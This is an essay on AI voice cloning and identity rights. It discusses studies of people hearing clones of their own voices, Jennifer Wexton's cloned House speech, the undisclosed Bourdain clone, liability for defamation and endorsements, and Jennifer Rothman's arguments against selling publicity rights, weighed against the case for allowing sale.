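For *It's not a representation of me* (2025), Michel, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 26 people with African, American, Australian, British or Indian accents after playing them clones of their own voices made with Speechify and ElevenLabs. Reactions ranged from delight to unease. Some laughed at their Speechify clones, which often flattened their accents or gave them the wrong one. Eight people couldn't tell their ElevenLabs clone from their own recording, and one suspected that the researchers had copied the file. The better clones also caused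 more worry about misuse, and 52% of responses favoured a robotic clone, so that people could tell it wasn't human.

A few interviewees liked the flattened versions and considered using them for presentations. *AI Twin* (2026) describes a system that does this on purpose, giving English learners a practice partner with their own timbre and a standard English accent. The paper warns that such a voice may not match the way the learner would naturally come to speak. A speaker may therefore like a clone because it sounds like someone she would like to be, even if it misrepresents her.

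None of these studies followed people who had used a clone for months. Research on people who rely on speech devices comes closer. *When voices can be cloned* (2026), a study of singers, reviews this work and reports that users judge an AI voice partly by whether they recognise themselves in it and whether it gives them a sense of agency.

### Jennifer Wexton and Anthony Bourdain

Jennifer Wexton, then a member of Congress from Virginia, lost the ability to speak clearly because of progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease. In May 2024 she began using an ordinary text-to-speech app on the House floor. ElevenLabs then offered to clone her voice, and her staff sent the company more than an hour of her speeches and public appearances, according to WFDD's *Neurological disease stole Rep. Jennifer Wexton's voice*. That July she used the clone to give a speech on the House floor. ABC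 News' *A neurological disorder stole her voice. Jennifer Wexton takes it back* described it as probably the first speech given there through a cloned voice.

Her speeches were still her own, because she decided what to say, was in the room when the clone said it, and could have corrected it. The clone restored the sound that people knew her by, but it didn't make the speeches any more hers, since an earlier robotic voice had delivered her words just as faithfully.

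Even with a cloned voice, Wexton could no longer give "impassioned impromptu speeches" in debates, she told NPR in an interview published by Michigan Public (2024). A system that improvised replies for her might have restored some of that speed, but she would not have chosen the words.

The chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain died in 2018. For the 2021 documentary *Roadrunner*, the director Morgan Neville used a clone of Bourdain's voice for three lines that Bourdain had written but never recorded. The Week's *New Anthony Bourdain documentary controversially uses an 'A.I. model of his voice'* describes a scene in which a friend starts reading an email from Bourdain and Bourdain's voice takes over. The film didn't disclose the cloning. Neville revealed it in an interview with *The New Yorker*, and joked that "we can have a documentary-ethics panel about it later".

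The producer Lydia Tenaglia defended the lines to MovieMaker, saying, "Those were his words." Her defence has merit, because the film didn't invent opinions for a dead man. But Bourdain wrote the email to one friend. He didn't choose to read it to a cinema audience, or choose the tone in which the software read it. The friend was already reading the email on screen, so viewers would have learned its contents without the clone, which added only the impression that Bourdain had said it aloud.

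Tenaglia also thought Bourdain would have laughed and approved. She knew him well, but this is still a guess, and those close to him disagreed. Neville said he had checked with Bourdain's widow and literary executor, but Ottavia Busia-Bourdain, from whom Bourdain had separated, publicly denied saying he would have been fine with it.

KQED's *Artificial Intelligence Brought Anthony Bourdain's Voice Back To Life. Should It Have?* reports that Neville wanted the cloned lines to blend in with genuine recordings, so a caption would have addressed much of the criticism. It would not have shown what Bourdain wanted, though. Some state laws give heirs control over digital replicas of the dead, but an heir's permission is only a substitute for the speaker's own. A speaker who cares about this should leave written instructions that name the texts a clone may read, the person who decides and the date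 its use must end.

### Who answers for a false statement?

Suppose the host's clone falsely tells listeners that a local builder cheats his customers. Under US law, the builder can sue those who made or published the statement if they were sufficiently at fault. A private person generally has to prove that they were at least careless. Public officials and public figures have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

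If the host wrote the script, she is as responsible for it as if she had read it aloud herself. If a client wrote it and published it under licence, the client is the obvious defendant, and the host's liability depends on what she did and knew.

*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which established the rule for public officials, also involved people whose names were attached to words they hadn't written. A civil rights advert in the newspaper listed four Alabama ministers as supporters, though they said nobody had asked them. An Alabama jury held them and the newspaper liable for $500,000. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment, noting that even if the ministers had authorised the use of their names, nothing showed that they knew of any errors or had been reckless about them. A host who licensed her voice and never saw the script could make a similar argument, but if a private builder sued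 her, she would also have to show that she hadn't been careless.

A right to review each script lets the host refuse words she doesn't believe, but once she has approved a script, she can no longer say she knew nothing about it. She should therefore ask the client to agree to cover her costs if its script leads to a lawsuit.

When a clone improvises, it can say something false that nobody chose, but someone can still be responsible for it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case wasn't about defamation, but the reasoning would fit a host who puts an improvising clone on her own website.

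Fault is harder to prove. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled against the radio host Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and the journalist who received the claim hadn't believed it. A warning may give less protection to a host who clones her voice, because people listen to her for information they trust. If she learns that the clone has been inventing accusations and leaves it running, she will struggle to argue that she wasn't at fault.

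Paid endorsements have more specific rules. Under guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, an advertiser may use an endorsement only while it has good reason to believe that the endorser still holds the view. An endorser presented as using the product must really have used it when she gave the endorsement. According to the guidance, last revised in 2023, endorsers can also be liable for claims they know or should know are deceptive, and for hiding that they were paid. The guidance isn't binding by itself, but the agency uses it to decide when an advert is illegally deceptive. A separate rule in force since October 2024 bans fake testimonials, including fake celebrity testimonials, with penalties that can exceed $50,000 for each violation.

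If a mattress company uses a host's cloned voice to say "I sleep on this every night" and she has never seen the mattress, the advert is deceptive even if her licence allows adverts. Disclosing that the voice is AI wouldn't help, because listeners would still think the claim was about her. "This mattress costs $900" is safer because it doesn't depend on her experience.

### Why Jennifer Rothman opposes selling an identity

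A licence lets someone else use a voice for a time, whereas an outright sale would let the buyer decide permanently what the voice says. Jennifer Rothman, an American law professor, argued against such sales in *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* (2012), before convincing clones were widely available. The paper distinguishes the "identity-holder", the person whose name, face or voice it is, from the "publicity-holder", who owns the right to exploit it. If the law lets people sell that right, the two can be different people with opposing interests.

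Rothman's main example is O.J. Simpson. A civil court had found the former football star liable for two deaths, and the family of one victim, Ronald Goldman, was trying to collect an unpaid judgment of $33.5 million. In 2006 the family asked a California court to transfer Simpson's right of publicity to them. The judge refused and compared the transfer to involuntary servitude. Rothman points out that with that right, the Goldmans could have sold T-shirts on which Simpson appeared to confess, created digital images of him endorsing products, or tried to stop him from using his own identity commercially.

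Simpson is a good test of the principle because few people will feel sorry for him. Rothman argues that control over an identity is closely connected to freedom of speech and association, which people can't sell. Someone who owned a celebrity's identity could make her appear to support a company she despises, or stop her from supporting a cause she believes in. The right to control her identity protects her income, her dignity and her autonomy, meaning her power to decide how she presents herself. Money may make up for a lost fee, but it doesn't undo her experience of hearing herself promote something she hates.

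She also argues that a buyer can never really separate an identity from the person. Unlike someone who sells a house, someone who sells her voice still has to live with what people think she said.

Consumer protection law treats an advert that falsely implies a celebrity's approval as deceptive, but Rothman points out that it would protect people less if selling the rights to one's face or voice became common. Audiences would learn that a familiar face or voice no longer implied the person's approval, so the adverts would mislead fewer of them.

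She would still allow licences for a narrow use and a limited time, and suggests one to three years. An exclusive licence might be acceptable if the company could claim only damages for a breach and could not stop the person from using their own identity. Consent to appear in a film would last as long as the film, but a studio would need new permission to recreate the actor in a sequel. Children might be able to cancel licences when they grew up. After a person's death, she would let relatives control the right for a limited period or a single generation, but wouldn't let companies own it.

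The NO FAKES Act would also ban outright transfers during a person's lifetime, but its ten-year limit on licences is much looser than hers.

### Cousteau's legacy and Hayley Paige's name

Two American disputes show what can happen when someone else owns a person's identity. Neither involved a clone.

The ocean explorer Jacques-Yves Cousteau, who died in 1997, transferred exclusive rights in his name, voice, likeness and signature to the Cousteau Society, the non-profit he had founded. The Society sued his granddaughter Céline Cousteau for using his name and image to promote environmental documentaries she made after his death. In October 2020, ruling only on a motion to dismiss, a federal judge in Connecticut dismissed the claims that her films infringed the Society's trademarks, but let related trademark claims and publicity claims under French law continue, according to Bloomberg Law's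 *Cousteau's Granddaughter Beats Some Claims in Family IP Dispute* (2020).

The case illustrates Rothman's concern, because an organisation was using rights in a dead man's identity to restrict how his granddaughter presented her connection with him. It also raises a difficulty for Rothman's proposal to keep the right with relatives. Cousteau himself chose the Society to look after his legacy, and Counsel Stack's *Cousteau Society, Inc. v. Cousteau*, which reproduces the opinion, describes this granddaughter as estranged. A rule meant to protect Cousteau's autonomy would have overridden his decision. An exception for a non-profit that the person chose in writing would avoid this, but would still leave the family with little say.

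Hayley Paige Gutman designed wedding dresses for JLM Couture from 2011 to 2020 and built up its Hayley Paige brand. Her contract gave the company rights to her name. After she and the company fell out, a New York federal judge temporarily barred her from using her name in business and gave JLM control of social media accounts that she had run.

She appealed twice. In January 2022 the appeals court upheld the ban on using her name but set aside the order giving JLM exclusive control of the accounts, according to IP Update's *#Blessed?* (2022). The trial judge then gave JLM control again and enforced a five-year restriction on her identifying herself as the designer of certain goods. In January 2024 the appeals court set aside both rulings. It held that the judge should have decided who owned the accounts as for any other property, starting with who owned them when they were created, and should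 have considered whether the five-year restriction was reasonable.

Gutman then got back the accounts, which had more than a million followers, but not her name. In May 2024, the judge's revised order still required her to get written permission from JLM's chief executive before using it in trade, including in television appearances (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *JLM Couture, Inc. v. Gutman*, 2024). She recovered the name later that month through a settlement, which her lawyers at Haynes Boone (2024) announced.

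The appeals therefore helped Gutman with the accounts and the restriction on her work, but they didn't establish that a person can always take her name back. In the meantime she had worked under another name, Cheval. A podcaster who sold her voice on similar terms couldn't do the same, because presenting a show in someone else's voice would mean giving up the one her listeners know. JLM could put Gutman's name on a dress she hadn't designed, and a company that owned a clone of her voice could also use it to tell her followers that she loved the dress.

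Rothman returned to these conflicts in *Navigating the Identity Thicket* (2022), where she imagines Tiger Woods losing control of the company that holds rights in his name and likeness. She argues that trademark law has long protected personal dignity as well as business interests, and that courts should limit transfers of marks that can't be separated from a living person. Such limits would protect someone like Gutman better than the appeals did, but they would also make a business named after its founder harder to sell.

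### The case for letting people sell

The usual American view has been that people can sell the right of publicity like other property. In 1982 Georgia's highest court said that it "could hardly be called a 'right'" if its owner couldn't transfer it. Lemley (2019), reviewing a later book by Rothman, argues that even the right of privacy, from which the right of publicity grew, was a property right. Rothman answers that calling the right property doesn't settle whether people can sell it, since the law restricts sales of many kinds of property.

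The practical argument for allowing sale is about money and bargaining power. Suppose a narrator's clone earns her $10,000 a year. With future income discounted at 5% a year, three years of fees are worth about $27,000 today, and a permanent income about $200,000. A ban on selling doesn't cost her the whole difference, because she can license the clone again every three years. But under a ban she can't pass on the risk that her voice will go out of fashion, or raise the larger sum now to buy a house or pay for medical treatment. A buyer with permanent rights would also have more reason to promote the voice and pay for lawsuits against people who copy it.

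Selling may also be an exercise of autonomy, since an adult who understands the bargain might sensibly prefer a large payment to years of approving adverts. The law professors Melissa Jacoby and Diane Zimmerman make a related argument about debtors, which Rothman discusses. They accept that creditors who took over a debtor's publicity rights would choose her commercial associations, but they think this wouldn't affect her politics or deepest beliefs, or force her to work.

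Voice clones weaken that argument. In 2012 an owner needed old footage and expensive animation to make a celebrity appear to say something new. A clone can now produce new statements continuously, and audiences will hear many of them as the celebrity's opinions. The bargaining argument is also less convincing for ordinary narrators than for stars. If companies could demand permanent rights, many would put them in the standard contract, and a narrator who needed the job would sign for nowhere near $200,000. Limiting what companies can ask for may strengthen the narrator's position.

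Providing for heirs is the best reason to allow some transfer. A narrator with a terminal illness may have little to leave her children except her recordings and her clone. Rothman's plan would let the children license the clone for a while after her death, but they might need the money sooner, and buyers will pay less for a right that will soon expire. A long licence with a share of the income could meet much of that need if it named the kinds of books the clone could read and let someone she trusted refuse any others.
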